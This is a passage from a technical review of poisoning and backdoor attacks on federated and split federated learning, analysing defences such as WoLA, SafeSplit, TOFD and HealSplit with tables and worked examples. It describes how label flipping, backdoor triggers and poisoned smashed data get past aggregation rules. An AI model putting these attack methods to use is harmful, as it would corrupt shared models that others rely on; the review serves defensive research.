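| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9 | 69.3 | 48.8 | 38.9 | 31.2 |
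| Purchase100 | 52.6 | 45.7 | 33.0 | 19.5 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.0 | 42.7 | 34.2 | 21.3 | 22.5 |

With six attackers, the false reports lowered WoLA's performance by at most seven points. With eight, they lowered it by 10 to 16 points, which put WoLA slightly behind the best earlier method on CIFAR-10.

Because every client still uses the same target, false reports lead the honest clients to agree on the wrong mix of classes rather than to disagree with each other. Aggregation bias doesn't measure this harm, because it is the distance from the honest mean, and the false reports have moved that mean.

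Erbani and colleagues call this the worst case, but they prove only that it moves a plain average of the reports as far as possible. They don't prove that it is the worst attack on the geometric median, or that it reduces accuracy the most. An attacker who wants the model to read 3s as 8s might prefer to claim that nobody has any 3s. Honest clients would then give their correctly labelled 3s less weight, so those 3s would do less to counteract the flipped ones.

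Reporting label shares also gives up some privacy. A hospital's shares, for example, reveal what fraction of its patients have each disease. Erbani and colleagues assume a trusted server and suggest secure aggregation for cases where clients don't trust it. But secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the shares, so it can compute their plain average and not their geometric median. If the target comes from outside knowledge instead, each client can compute its weights without reporting its shares.

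### Rare, missing and unusual classes

If a class makes up 0.1% of a client's data and its target share is 10%, the client must give each example of that class a weight of 100. Only about one in eight random batches of 128 contains such an example. These examples therefore contribute nothing to most of the client's gradients but occasionally swing one hard towards the class. In one set of tests with five attackers, larger batches improved WoLA consistently on Fashion-MNIST and less consistently on CIFAR-10. The researchers also capped the length of each gradient, which limits the swings. They suggest a threshold on the weights as future work, but this would leave the rarest classes underweighted.

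The weights can't help when a client has no examples of a class, because there is no loss for them to multiply. If each client holds a single class, WoLA shortens the honest clients' gradients without changing their directions. McMahan and colleagues' sorted MNIST data, in which most clients have two digits, would be nearly as difficult.

Missing classes can even make an attack easier. Suppose a class makes up half the data of two clients and is absent from eight others of the same size. It accounts for 10% of all the data, so its target is 10%. In ordinary training, the two clients each give the class a weight of 0.5, for a total of 1.0. Under WoLA, each gives it 0.1, for a total of 0.2. A malicious client that ignores WoLA and fills half its data with relabelled examples of the class gives them a weight of 0.5. That is less than the two honest clients' total under ordinary averaging but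 more than their total under WoLA. WoLA also gives the class only a fifth of the weight it should have in the honest clients' mean, so the equivalence with ordinary training no longer holds.

WoLA does not correct differences within a class either. If one hospital's scanner produces darker images, its class gradients will differ from everyone else's, and weighting all hospitals to the same mix of diseases won't change that. The weighting may increase the difference, because a disease that is rare at that hospital gets a larger weight there. Erbani and colleagues made their data uneven only through label skew, and they did not test missing classes, very large weights or differing images separately.

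### Poisoned labels and defences that punish likeness

WoLA makes honest clients alike but does not identify or suppress false labels. Suppose a client has 99 correctly labelled frogs and one frog labelled as a dog, and the target is again one third per class. The mislabelled frog gets a weight of about 33 and the others about 0.34 each, so the one wrong label counts as much as the 99 correct ones. The wrong label can come from an honest mistake as well as an attack.

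The weights limit one kind of poisoning if the malicious clients apply them. In an earlier example, ten clients filled their datasets with 1s labelled as 7s and contributed more false examples than the other ninety clients had true ones. Under WoLA, with a target of 10% per digit, each of the ten could give its false 7s a total weight of only 0.1, as much as each honest client gives its true 1s. The true labels would then outweigh the false ones nine to one. Malicious clients might apply the weights if, for example, malware altered a phone's data but not its training software. An attacker who controls the software can leave out the weights, and the false examples would again outweigh the true ones.

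FedLC, DMFL and FedDisk also adjust for label skew on the client, but their designers assumed that every client was honest. FedLC and DMFL change the model's outputs before computing the loss, so that locally rare classes get a wider margin, and FedDisk learns a weight for each example. Erbani and colleagues excluded these methods from their comparison, partly because they are hard to tune when clients have different data and some clients may lie. Their experiments therefore don't show whether WoLA's weights work better against attackers than another correction for skew.

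All four rules in those experiments treat closeness to other clients as a sign of honesty, or at least favour the middle of the group. WoLA is designed to make honest clients more similar, so it could do harm with a defence that penalises similarity, such as FoolsGold. In the hospital experiment of Tertulino and colleagues, FoolsGold gave all the weight to the sybils once noise had made them less similar to one another than the honest hospitals were.

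LFighter has the same weakness because it discards the group with the lower score for size and spread. If WoLA brought 11 honest clients to an average largest angle of 5 degrees while six attackers stayed at 30 degrees, the honest group would score 3.2 and the attackers 10.6, so LFighter would discard the honest clients. Erbani and colleagues did not test WoLA with either defence.

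## What changes when the model is split between clients and server

WoLA relies on each client to reweight its own loss, and a malicious client can ignore the weights. In split federated learning, clients usually send smashed data and labels to the main server, which computes the loss and could apply the weights to every client's examples. The server would still have to trust the labels that clients send.

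### What each server receives

In ordinary federated learning, the server gets one update per client, while in split federated learning, the main server gets the smashed data (the output of the client's layers) and the client's claimed label for every training example. The server can't see the image, so it can't check the label directly, but it can check whether the smashed data resemble those of other examples with the same label. It also computes the gradients for its own layers, so clients can influence those layers only through their smashed data and labels.

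The fed server, which combines the client-side layers, receives only the weights of those first few layers. Xie and Lyu attribute the weakness of defences borrowed from federated learning to this limited access to complete updates. The limitation matters most for FoolsGold and LFighter, which compare clients' output-layer gradients. The main server now computes those gradients. It could compute them separately for each client and compare the results, but this would miss a client that tampers only with the weights it sends to the fed server.

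Secure aggregation could still hide the client-side weights, but not the smashed data, because the main server has to run each example through its layers. Exposing this data makes poison easier to look for but reduces privacy, since a curious server can try to reconstruct the original inputs, as Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues explain in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025).

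### Two ways in for a shared pattern

Malicious clients who shift their client-side weights in the same direction move the fed server's average as they would any other average. They can also influence the server's layers, which are trained on smashed data from all clients. If several clients relabel 3s as 8s, the main server receives similar smashed data with conflicting labels, and the larger group's label tends to prevail, as in ordinary federated learning. Some versions of the method compute a separate gradient for each client before combining them, so the main server can use a robust aggregation rule. Others train a single copy of the server's layers on one client's data after another, so the main server has nothing to aggregate.

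False labels train the server's layers towards a mistake, and the gradient that the server sends back then trains the client's layers towards the same mistake.

Ismail and Shukla (2023), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*, measured the effect with plain averaging. They divided MNIST digits among ten clients and recordings of five types of heartbeat among five clients. In one attack, the malicious clients relabelled one class as another. In the other, which Ismail and Shukla call untargeted, they gave all their examples the same label. The table shows accuracy in per cent when 40% of the clients were malicious.

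| Data | Layers on the client | No attack | One class relabelled | Everything given one label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 2 of 10 | 96.5 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Digits | 4 of 10 | 96.5 | 90.6 | 86.1 |
| Heartbeats | 2 of 6 | 88.9 | 83.2 | 33.9 |
| Heartbeats | 3 of 6 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 26.5 |

With 20% malicious clients, the single-label attack caused a drop of less than two points in every case except the heartbeat model with three client-side layers, which dropped by about 14 points.

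If 40% of clients give every heartbeat the same label and the classes are equally common, 52% of all heartbeat labels name that class. With two layers on the client, the attacked model recognised 97% of the heartbeats in one class, up from 50%, but only a tenth of the heartbeats it assigned to that class belonged to it. True labels still outnumbered false ones by three to two within each class, which should have been enough if the model could distinguish the classes. It distinguished them poorly even before the attack, when only 40% of its assignments to this class were correct. That may be why the attack did much less damage on the digits, which are easier to tell apart.

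The simulations are small, and 40% of the heartbeat clients is two clients. Ismail and Shukla also did not test attackers who each chose a different label, so the experiment does not separate the effect of sharing a label from the effect of having many false labels.

### When clients take turns

In the original form of split learning, clients train one after another and their weights are not averaged. Each client starts from the previous client's weights, including any poisoning, so the attackers' share of the clients matters less than their place in the training order.

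Suppose each client moves a weight halfway towards a target value, which is 0 for eight honest clients and 1 for two attackers. If all ten start from the same model and the server averages their updates, the weight settles at 0.2. If they update the weight one after another and the attackers go last, it ends each cycle at about 0.75. If the attackers go first, the honest clients bring it down to 0.003. Honest clients are less likely to undo a backdoor this way, because they have no examples with the trigger.

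Rieger and colleagues designed SafeSplit for a U-shaped version of this scheme. The clients keep the labels and the first and last layers. The server runs only the middle layers, called the backbone, so it sees neither the labels nor the model's outputs. It also can't reliably compare clients' updates, because two clients with identical data may change the model differently if they start from different weights. Rieger and colleagues reject FoolsGold here because attackers who share an aim no longer need to send similar updates.

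Removing an attacker is also harder. If the server discovers at the end of a cycle that the third of ten clients planted a backdoor, the seven clients after it have already trained on the poisoned model. SafeSplit therefore checks the backbone after every turn. With ten clients, it works as follows:

1. The server keeps the backbones from the last ten turns and computes how each client changed the backbone it started from.
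2. It applies a frequency transform to each change and keeps the low frequencies, which change most when a network learns new behaviour. Each change gets a score equal to its total distance from the six most similar changes.
3. It gives each backbone another score based on how far the direction of its parameters turned, again compared with the closest turns.
4. A backbone passes if it is among the six lowest on both scores. The next client starts from the most recent one that passes, together with the first and last layers that belong to it.

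A skipped client stays in the queue and can contribute again later. Like Krum, the check treats closeness as a sign of honesty and assumes most clients are honest. Because it ranks the backbones instead of using a fixed limit, four out of ten fail each score even if nobody is attacking. In a test without attackers, SafeSplit reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.3% to 66.6%.

With two malicious clients out of ten, a backdoor triggered by a coloured rectangle worked on every CIFAR-10 test image without a defence and on 0.3% with SafeSplit. A second backdoor made the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. SafeSplit reduced its success rate from 59.3% to zero but also lowered ordinary accuracy by about four points. Attackers who knew both scores and tried to keep them low also failed. Attackers who trained the backdoor only into the last layers, which the server never sees,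 failed even without SafeSplit.

In another variant, only the server holds the labels, and each client holds different information about the same examples, as when one bank knows a customer's income and another knows the repayment history. Clients can't flip labels they don't have, but they can still plant a backdoor by poisoning their smashed data. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four clients, one of them malicious, and 1% of the smashed data poisoned. One backdoor worked on 76% of CIFAR-10 test images without a defence and on 48% with Multi-Krum. With three malicious clients out of eight, these figures rose to 97% and 82%.

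Rules such as Multi-Krum depend on agreement among clients, but honest clients in this variant hold different pieces of each example, so there is little reason to expect them to agree. SecureSplit instead joins the pieces, compares whole examples, and discards those far from the median. This relies on most examples being clean. It kept the attack's success rate at 6% and 4% in the two tests.

### Whether splitting the model protects it

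In *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) argued that splitting the model limits the damage attackers can do, because a malicious client can alter only the weights it holds, and an aggregation rule such as the median works better against attacks on fewer weights. They compared ordinary and split federated learning with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attackers knew the honest clients' gradients and designed their updates to get past the server's rule. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for three choices of where to split each network.

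| Network and rule | Client holds whole model | Large part | Medium part | Small part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 49.3 | 41.4 | 29.4 | 9.1 |
| AlexNet, median | 29.2 | 29.1 | 26.3 | 7.4 |
| VGG11, trimmed mean | 47.0 | 46.0 | 40.9 | 14.7 |
| VGG11, median | 39.5 | 39.5 | 36.9 | 6.8 |

Both networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Khan and colleagues report a fivefold reduction in damage, but that applies only to the smallest client part, where the reduction ranges from about three to six times. With the large client part, three of the four combinations lost almost as much accuracy as in ordinary federated learning. The protection also failed when more clients were malicious. With AlexNet cut in the middle and 30% of the clients malicious, the model did no better than guessing.

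The server's layers trained on smashed data that the attackers had not altered directly. Those layers may also have partly adapted to the damaged client-side layers, which would help explain why a small client part did so well. Khan and colleagues suggested studying poisoned smashed data in later work.

*MISA* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack of the same name that poisons both the smashed data and the client-side weights so that the client and server parts of the model no longer match. For example, the server's layers might recognise a cat when some feature exceeds 0, and cats might usually score 3. The model still recognises these cats if the attack only lowers the feature by 2 or only raises the threshold to 2. If it does both, the cats score 1 against a threshold of 2, and the model misses them.

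They also used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with mild label skew and a network split after the third of five convolutional layers. The table again shows accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Rule | Smashed data only | Client weights only | Both (MISA) | Attack of Khan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 5.9 | 4.8 | 15.2 | 42.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.6 | 30.0 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
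| Median | 5.6 | 22.7 | 37.9 | 30.8 |

Under Krum and the median, poisoning both parts caused a larger loss than the sum of the losses from poisoning each part alone, which supports the idea of a misfit. Under the trimmed mean, the loss was slightly smaller than that sum. Label flipping caused a loss of about seven points under each rule.

The last column complicates the reply to Khan and colleagues. Khan and colleagues' attack, which alters only the client-side weights, caused a drop of 28 to 42 points here, so much of the damage didn't require poisoned smashed data. Clients also held a fairly large part of the network, and Khan and colleagues had already found that splitting gives little protection in that case. MISA's attackers don't need to know which rule the server uses, but the attack's calculation uses the honest clients' models, which real attackers would have to estimate. Wan and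 colleagues did not run the same network in ordinary federated learning, so their results show that a split model can be badly damaged but not whether splitting reduces the damage.

### Measurements from 2026

*TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026) uses a larger network to compare the entry points on MNIST, again with 20 malicious clients out of 100. In its defence, also called TOFD, the main server compares clients' smashed data for each class with a running description built from data that passed earlier checks, and it discards outlying examples instead of whole clients. The server also trains an auxiliary model on the rejected examples and pushes the main model's predictions away from the auxiliary model's. The table gives accuracy in per cent on evenly spread data.

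| What attackers poison | FedAvg | Median | Krum | FLTrust | TOFD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 95.6 | 92.3 | 93.9 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| Inputs | 10.7 | 88.9 | 92.0 | 11.0 | 92.9 |
| Weights | 18.6 | 89.3 | 91.8 | 71.6 | 94.0 |
| Smashed data | 91.9 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 30.1 | 95.4 |
| Labels | 60.0 | 83.0 | 89.8 | 69.4 | 92.7 |
| Labels and smashed data | 43.0 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 15.5 | 83.7 |
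| Weights and smashed data | 65.7 | 74.7 | 84.3 | 63.6 | 93.4 |

Splitting the model doesn't make plain averaging safe, since poisoned inputs reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The median and Krum prevented most of that damage but did worse than plain averaging when the attackers poisoned only smashed data. FLTrust, which resisted XFED best in ordinary federated learning, did even worse.

The evidence for a misfit between the two parts is mixed. Under plain averaging, poisoning labels and smashed data together caused a 53-point loss, more than the 39-point total from poisoning each separately. But poisoning weights and smashed data together, as MISA does, did far less damage than poisoning weights alone. Xie and colleagues do not explain this.

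The label results also differ sharply from those of Ismail and Shukla. With 20% malicious clients and plain averaging, false labels caused a drop of 36 points here and about half a point in their earlier digit experiment with two client-side layers. The network, the number of clients and the relabelling scheme all differ, so the share of malicious clients alone is a poor predictor of harm.

TOFD did best in every row, but it was less effective against combined attacks on skewed data. When attackers poisoned both inputs and smashed data, raising their share from 5% to 25% lowered TOFD's accuracy from 91.0% to 79.1% and the median's from 87.9% to 71.2%.

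## A teacher model that weighs labels by their influence

TOFD compares each example with a running description of its class. HealSplit, Xie and Lyu's defence, instead compares examples with one another, because examples that clients have poisoned in the same way should look alike. A detector on the main server flags suspicious smashed data, a generator produces replacements, and a "student" model determines which replacements to accept. The student learns partly from the debiasing teacher, an auxiliary model meant to counteract the bias caused by shared attack patterns.

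The teacher model weighs labels by their influence, meaning how much training on one label helps or harms the learning of another. It gives more weight to labels that help it recognise poison and less to labels that hinder it. The detector provides the information this requires, namely which examples are suspicious and how the examples relate to each other.

### Scoring examples by their neighbours

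The detector is based on Xie and Lyu's finding that, in smashed data, poisoned examples form clusters that are "locally dense, yet globally isolated". These examples lie close to each other and have few connections to clean ones. The plot illustrating this marks the data of one malicious client, so it doesn't show whether examples from several malicious clients fall into the same cluster.

To find these clusters, the server builds a graph over $K$ examples of smashed data, $z_1$ to $z_K$. It links two examples if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, and gives the link the strength

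$$W_{kj} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_k - z_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the median distance between points in the graph. A link of length $\sigma$ has a strength of 0.61, and one twice as long has a strength of 0.14.

Each example then gets a topological anomaly score $r_k$, calculated with personalised PageRank. PageRank was invented to rank web pages, and a page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. Here the server starts with $r_k = 1/(d_k + \epsilon)$, where $d_k$ is the number of links example $k$ has (its degree) and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then updates all the scores repeatedly:

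$$r_k \leftarrow \alpha \sum_{w \in N(k)} \frac{r_w}{d_w} + (1-\alpha)\,v_k$$

$N(k)$ is the set of examples linked to $k$. In each update, every example passes a fraction $\alpha$ of its score to its neighbours in equal parts and receives a fixed amount, $(1-\alpha)v_k$. "Personalised" means that this amount can differ between examples. The link strengths $W$ don't appear in the update, so they affect the scores only if $d$ is meant to be the total strength of an example's links instead of their number.

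The server flags the examples with the lowest scores as poisoned. Whether those are the right ones depends on $v$, which Xie and Lyu don't define. Suppose there are six examples. Three clean ones form a chain, A–B–C, and three poisoned ones are all linked to each other but to nothing else. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores settle at these values:

| Allowance $v$ | A and C | B | Each poisoned example |
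| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all six | 0.139 | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| Smaller for examples with more links ($\propto 1/d$) | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Only for clean examples | 0.278 | 0.444 | 0 |

With equal allowances, the detector would flag A and C before any of the poisoned examples. An isolated cluster neither gains nor loses score overall, so its members end up at the average. Clean examples at the edge of the graph fall below it. The other two choices give the poisoned examples the lowest scores, but the last one requires the server to already know which examples are clean. The starting values also favour examples with few links, but their effect shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$ with every update.

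To set the threshold, the server estimates the density of the scores and finds the value where it is lowest. This is presumably meant to be the gap between a group of low scores and the rest, although the formula doesn't restrict the search to that region. The threshold is the lower of this value and the $\rho$-th percentile of the scores, so at most about $\rho$% of the examples can be flagged. If $\rho$ were 20 and 30% of the examples were poisoned, at least a third of the poisoned ones would go unflagged. Xie and Lyu describe the threshold as adaptive but give no value for $\rho$.

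The graph contains smashed data but no labels. If a client only relabels its 3s as 8s, its 3s produce the same smashed data as an honest client's, at least at the start of a round, when both clients have the same layers. The false labels can affect the graph only after training on them has changed the client's layers. Honest examples can also form dense, isolated clusters, for instance if one hospital's scanner produces unusually dark images. LFighter has a similar problem with tight groups of honest clients.

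### Three tasks in one model

The debiasing teacher has the structure of the server's part of the network and learns three tasks from the smashed data:

- Task $a$ is to say whether an example is poisoned. The correct answer, for training purposes, is whatever the detector decided.
- Task $b$ is to say which client sent the example, which the server knows.
- Task $c$ is to say which class the example belongs to, according to the label that the client sent.

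Because the tasks share most of the teacher's weights, training on one affects the others. If the gradients for two labels are $g_1$ and $g_2$, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the first label changes the loss on the second by about $-\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$. The step lowers the second label's loss if the gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposite ones.

Xie and Lyu measure this with the cosine between the two gradients, which they call the gradient interaction score. They arrange the scores in two matrices, each with one row for "clean" and one for "poisoned". $G_{(a,b)}$ has a column for each client, and $G_{(a,c)}$ has a column for each class. Neither matrix pairs clients with classes, so if one client's 8s look wrong but its other digits look normal, the teacher can get this information only from the detector's flags.

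### From cosines to weights

The teacher doesn't use the cosines directly as weights. It combines them with the graph, so that labels can also influence each other through chains of similar examples. For either pair of tasks, the result is the influence matrix

$$M = (1-\beta)\,E^\top\bigl(I_K - \beta\,\mathrm{RowNorm}(R \odot (E\,G\,F^\top))\bigr)^{-1}F$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $E$ has a row for each of the $K$ examples and a column each for "clean" and "poisoned". A 1 marks the example's flag, and the other entry is 0.
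- $F$ does the same for clients or for classes, depending on the pair of tasks.
- $EGF^\top$ is a $K \times K$ matrix. For the client task, its entry in row $k$ and column $j$ is the cosine between example $k$'s flag and example $j$'s client.
- $R$ is another $K \times K$ matrix, based on the anomaly scores, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.
- $\mathrm{RowNorm}$ rescales each row, here so that it sums to one.
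- $I_K$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1.

When no cosine is negative, we can read the formula as a set of random walks, one starting at each example. Before each step, a walk stops with probability $1-\beta$. Otherwise it moves to another example, chosen with probability proportional to the entry in $R$ times the cosine. The entry of $M$ for "clean" and "client 1" is the expected number of walks that start at a clean example and stop at one of client 1's examples.

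Xie and Lyu call $\beta$ the restart probability, but a larger $\beta$ makes the walks longer. The walks average $\beta/(1-\beta)$ steps, which is one for $\beta = 0.5$ and nine for $\beta = 0.9$.

The teacher's loss adds up three terms for each example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AD} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(\mathcal{L}_a + \lambda_b\,[M_{(a,b)}]_{y_k^a,\,y_k^b}\,\mathcal{L}_b + \lambda_c\,[M_{(a,c)}]_{y_k^a,\,y_k^c}\,\mathcal{L}_c\Bigr)$$

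$\mathcal{L}_a$, $\mathcal{L}_b$ and $\mathcal{L}_c$ are the example's losses on the three tasks, and $y_k^a$, $y_k^b$ and $y_k^c$ are its flag, client and class. The constants $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_c$ balance the tasks. The subscripts select one entry of $M$. For instance, if example 7 is flagged as poisoned and comes from client 2, its client-identification loss is multiplied by the entry for "poisoned" and "client 2". The poison-detection loss always has a weight of one.

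### An example with three samples

Suppose sample 1 is clean and comes from client 1, sample 2 is clean and comes from client 2, and sample 3 is poisoned and also comes from client 2. In $R$, every pair of samples is linked with strength 1 and no sample is linked to itself. The constant $\beta$ is 0.5, and the cosines are:

| $G$ | Client 1 | Client 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Poisoned | 0.1 | 0.9 |

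A walk at sample 1 can move to sample 2 or sample 3. Both belong to client 2, so both have a cosine of 0.2 with "clean", and the walk chooses each with probability 0.5. From sample 2, it moves to sample 1 with probability 0.8 and to sample 3 with probability 0.2. From sample 3, the probabilities are 0.1 for sample 1 and 0.9 for sample 2. The walks then stop at each sample with these probabilities:

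| Start | Stops at sample 1 | Stops at sample 2 | Stops at sample 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample 1 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Sample 2 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Sample 3 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

Adding the first two rows gives the walks that start at clean samples, and adding the last two columns gives the walks that stop at client 2. The influence matrix is therefore:

| $M$ | Client 1 | Client 2 |
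| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| Poisoned | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Compared with an unweighted loss, the teacher's loss gives 15% less weight to learning that sample 1 came from client 1 and 15% more to learning that sample 2 came from client 2. For sample 3, it gives 14% less weight to learning that the sample came from client 2. The 0.14 has no effect because client 1 sent no poisoned sample. All these weights are also multiplied by $\lambda_b$.

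These weight changes are nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the cosines. Sample 3 loses weight even though "poisoned" and "client 2" have the highest cosine, 0.9, and sample 2 gains weight even though "clean" and "client 2" have a cosine of only 0.2.

The reason is that $M$ depends heavily on how many samples carry each label. If all four cosines were equal, and so gave no information, $M$ would be [[0.8, 1.2], [0.2, 0.8]]. "Clean" would still have a larger row because there are two clean samples, and client 2 would still attract more walks because it sent two of the three samples. The actual cosines change these weights by only about 0.05. Dividing each weight by its value under equal cosines could isolate their effect. The three samples would then get weights of 1.07, 0.95 and 1.07, which follow the cosines, but Xie and Lyu don't include this step.

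Rescaling the rows also removes information about the cosines' absolute size. Sample 1's neighbours both have a low cosine of 0.2, but the walk would be the same if both cosines were 0.9.

### Label influence on graphs

The influence matrix adapts a method for data in which each item can have several correct labels. In *Multi-Label Node Classification with Label Influence Propagation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) study graphs such as networks of interacting proteins, where one protein may have many functions. They compared training a model on pairs of labels with training it on a single label. Some labels improved the model's performance on others, and some made it worse.

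Sun and colleagues estimate these influences in two ways. The first uses personalised PageRank to measure how strongly each node in the graph affects every other node, then adds up these effects for each pair of labels. The second uses the cosines between the labels' gradients. The method multiplies the two estimates, calculates an importance score for each label from the result, and multiplies the label's loss by that score. This should give more weight to labels that help many others and less to labels that harm many others.

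On a network of 3,233 proteins with 15 labels, this raised the average AUC from 59.5% to 65.7%. Using only the graph gave 62.0% and only the gradients 63.8%, so both estimates helped.

The printed formula for the importance scores has a problem that also helps to explain HealSplit's matrix. With $h$ labels, the vector of scores is

$$s = (I_h - \beta A)^{-1}\,\frac{1-\beta}{h}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $A$ is the influence matrix after a softmax, which makes all entries positive and each row sum to one. Multiplying such a matrix by a column of ones gives back a column of ones, so every label gets the same score, $1/h$. If the columns summed to one instead, labels with a strong influence on others would score higher, as intended. Sun and colleagues measured clear gains over training without label influence, so their code presumably does something other than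 the printed formula.

The same property makes each row of HealSplit's $M$ add up to the number of examples with that row's flag. The weights within a row can still differ because $F$ divides the total among the clients or classes.

### Two teachers for fake news

The idea of a debiasing teacher comes from research on fake news detection. *Dual-Teacher De-biasing Distillation Framework for Multi-domain Fake News Detection* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2023) addresses detectors that judge a news item partly by its subject. In the paper's Chinese dataset of 9,128 items, 76% of the disaster news is fake, compared with 27% of the finance news. An existing detector, M³FEND, wrongly labelled 21% of the true disaster news as fake, but only 2% of the true entertainment news.

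Li and colleagues train a student model with two teachers. The "unbiased" teacher learns to recognise fake news while a second objective pushes it towards features that don't reveal the subject. The "clean" teacher is an accurate detector that does use the subject. The balance between the teachers shifts during training, depending on how the student's accuracy and bias change.

The table shows the results on the Chinese data. F1 measures accuracy, and the bias measure adds up how far each subject's error rates are from the overall rates.

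| Model | F1 | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student trained alone | 0.914 | 1.12 |
| Student trained like the unbiased teacher | 0.897 | 0.68 |
| Student with both teachers | 0.929 | 0.75 |

With both teachers, the student kept most of the reduction in bias and gained accuracy. On English data, it had less than half of M³FEND's bias (0.27 against 0.59) but a slightly lower F1 (0.836 against 0.845).

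HealSplit also has two teachers, but its debiasing teacher learns to identify the client, whereas the unbiased teacher of Li and colleagues learns to ignore where an item comes from. HealSplit's teacher learns this because $\mathcal{L}_b$ enters its loss with a positive sign as long as $M$ is positive. This makes sense if the aim is to recognise attackers by the traces they leave. However, the teacher may also learn to associate poison with harmless peculiarities of a client's data, much as the fake-news detectors associated disasters with fakes.

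Li and colleagues can also measure the bias they want to remove, since they know each item's subject and whether the item is true, whereas a server under attack can't measure its aggregation bias.

### When an attacker chooses the labels

No one chose the protein networks' labels to change how the model weighs them. Some labels may be wrong or missing, and Sun and colleagues state that their method isn't meant to correct them. The method assumes that if two labels' gradients agree, learning one helps with the other.

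When malicious clients all flip the same class, their false labels produce this agreement too, and each client's labels make the others' easier to learn. A method that only rewarded agreement would therefore tend to reward the attack. HealSplit is designed to avoid this by comparing every label with "clean" and "poisoned", so that the model can learn what the attack looks like from agreement among flagged examples.

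The flagged examples stay in the teacher's training data with their false class labels, though, and the influence matrix can give those labels a large weight if the attackers share a target. Suppose ten clients send 100 examples each. Eight clients are honest, and their 800 examples are spread evenly over ten classes. The detector correctly flags all 200 examples from the other two. Suppose also that the graph links only examples that have the same flag and the same class label. No walk can then leave its group, so each entry of $M$ is the number of examples in that group, for any positive cosines.

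| | Attackers spread their labels over ten classes | Attackers label everything as an 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of each clean example in the class loss | 80 | 80 |
| Weight of each flagged example | 20 | 200 |
| Flagged examples' share of the total weight | 6% | 38% |

Without the influence matrix, the flagged examples would have 20% of the weight in both cases. The matrix reduces this share to 6% when the attackers use different labels but nearly doubles it when they all use the same one. This happens because each example in a group of $n$ has a weight of $n$, so the group's total weight is $n^2$, and a shared attack pattern puts all the poisoned examples into one large group. Dividing each weight by its value under equal cosines would also remove this effect.

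Real graphs will have links between groups, which would reduce the contrast. The teacher also learns from flags that mark these examples as poisoned, so a heavy weight on their false class labels does not necessarily make it rely on them. But the heavy weight does mean that the class task receives the most poison from the kind of attack the teacher is supposed to counteract.

For the client task, every client's examples in the same case get a weight of about 100, since each client sent 100 examples with the same flag. The matrix then hardly distinguishes between clients and mainly makes this task count 100 times as much as it would otherwise. The constants $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_c$ would have to offset such factors, which grow with the number of examples, but Xie and Lyu don't give the constants' values.

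Attackers can also try to change the cosines, because the gradients depend on the smashed data and the labels, and a malicious client chooses both. If some of its examples escape the detector, it could design them so that its gradients agree with those of the "clean" examples.

### Negative cosines

Cosines range from −1 to 1, and the negative ones matter because they indicate labels that harm each other. But a random walk can't have negative probabilities, and Xie and Lyu don't define $\mathrm{RowNorm}$ or explain what happens to negative entries.

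In the three-sample example, suppose the cosine between "clean" and "client 2" is −0.7 instead of 0.2. Sample 1's neighbours both have the value −0.7. Dividing each by their sum, −1.4, gives 0.5, exactly as before, so the conflict has disappeared. Sample 2's neighbours have the values 0.8 and −0.7, whose sum is 0.1, and dividing by it gives 8 and −7. The influence matrix becomes:

| $M$ | Client 1 | Client 2 |
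| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 2.77 | −0.77 |
| Poisoned | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Sample 2 now has a negative weight, so the teacher can lower its total loss by getting worse at recognising that sample's sender. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the total loss could fall indefinitely without the teacher learning anything useful. If the cosine were −0.8, the values for sample 2 would sum to zero and the calculation would fail. It also fails for any sample without links, because that sample's row contains only zeros.

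The server could fix this by replacing negative cosines with zero, but it would treat labels that harm each other the same as unrelated labels. It could also use a softmax, as Sun and colleagues do, which turns 0.8 and −0.7 into about 0.82 and 0.18. In their experiments, a softmax worked better than simple row normalisation, which they say may gradually flatten the differences between labels. In HealSplit, the softmax would have to skip pairs of examples that aren't linked. Otherwise it would turn their zeros into positive values, larger than those of linked pairs with negative cosines.

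### A matrix made from a list of scores

The formula for $M$ needs a $K \times K$ matrix $R$, which Xie and Lyu call the matrix of topological anomaly scores. But the detector produces only one score per example. There are several ways to turn $K$ scores into a matrix, and they lead to different teachers.

| Possible meaning of $R$ | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| The scores lie on the diagonal, with zeros elsewhere | Walks never leave their starting point, and $M$ only counts the examples with each pair of labels |
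| Each row repeats its own example's score | Row normalisation cancels the scores |
| Each column repeats its own example's score | Walks favour examples with high scores, which look clean |
| Each entry is the PageRank influence of one example on another | Walks favour examples that are close in the graph |

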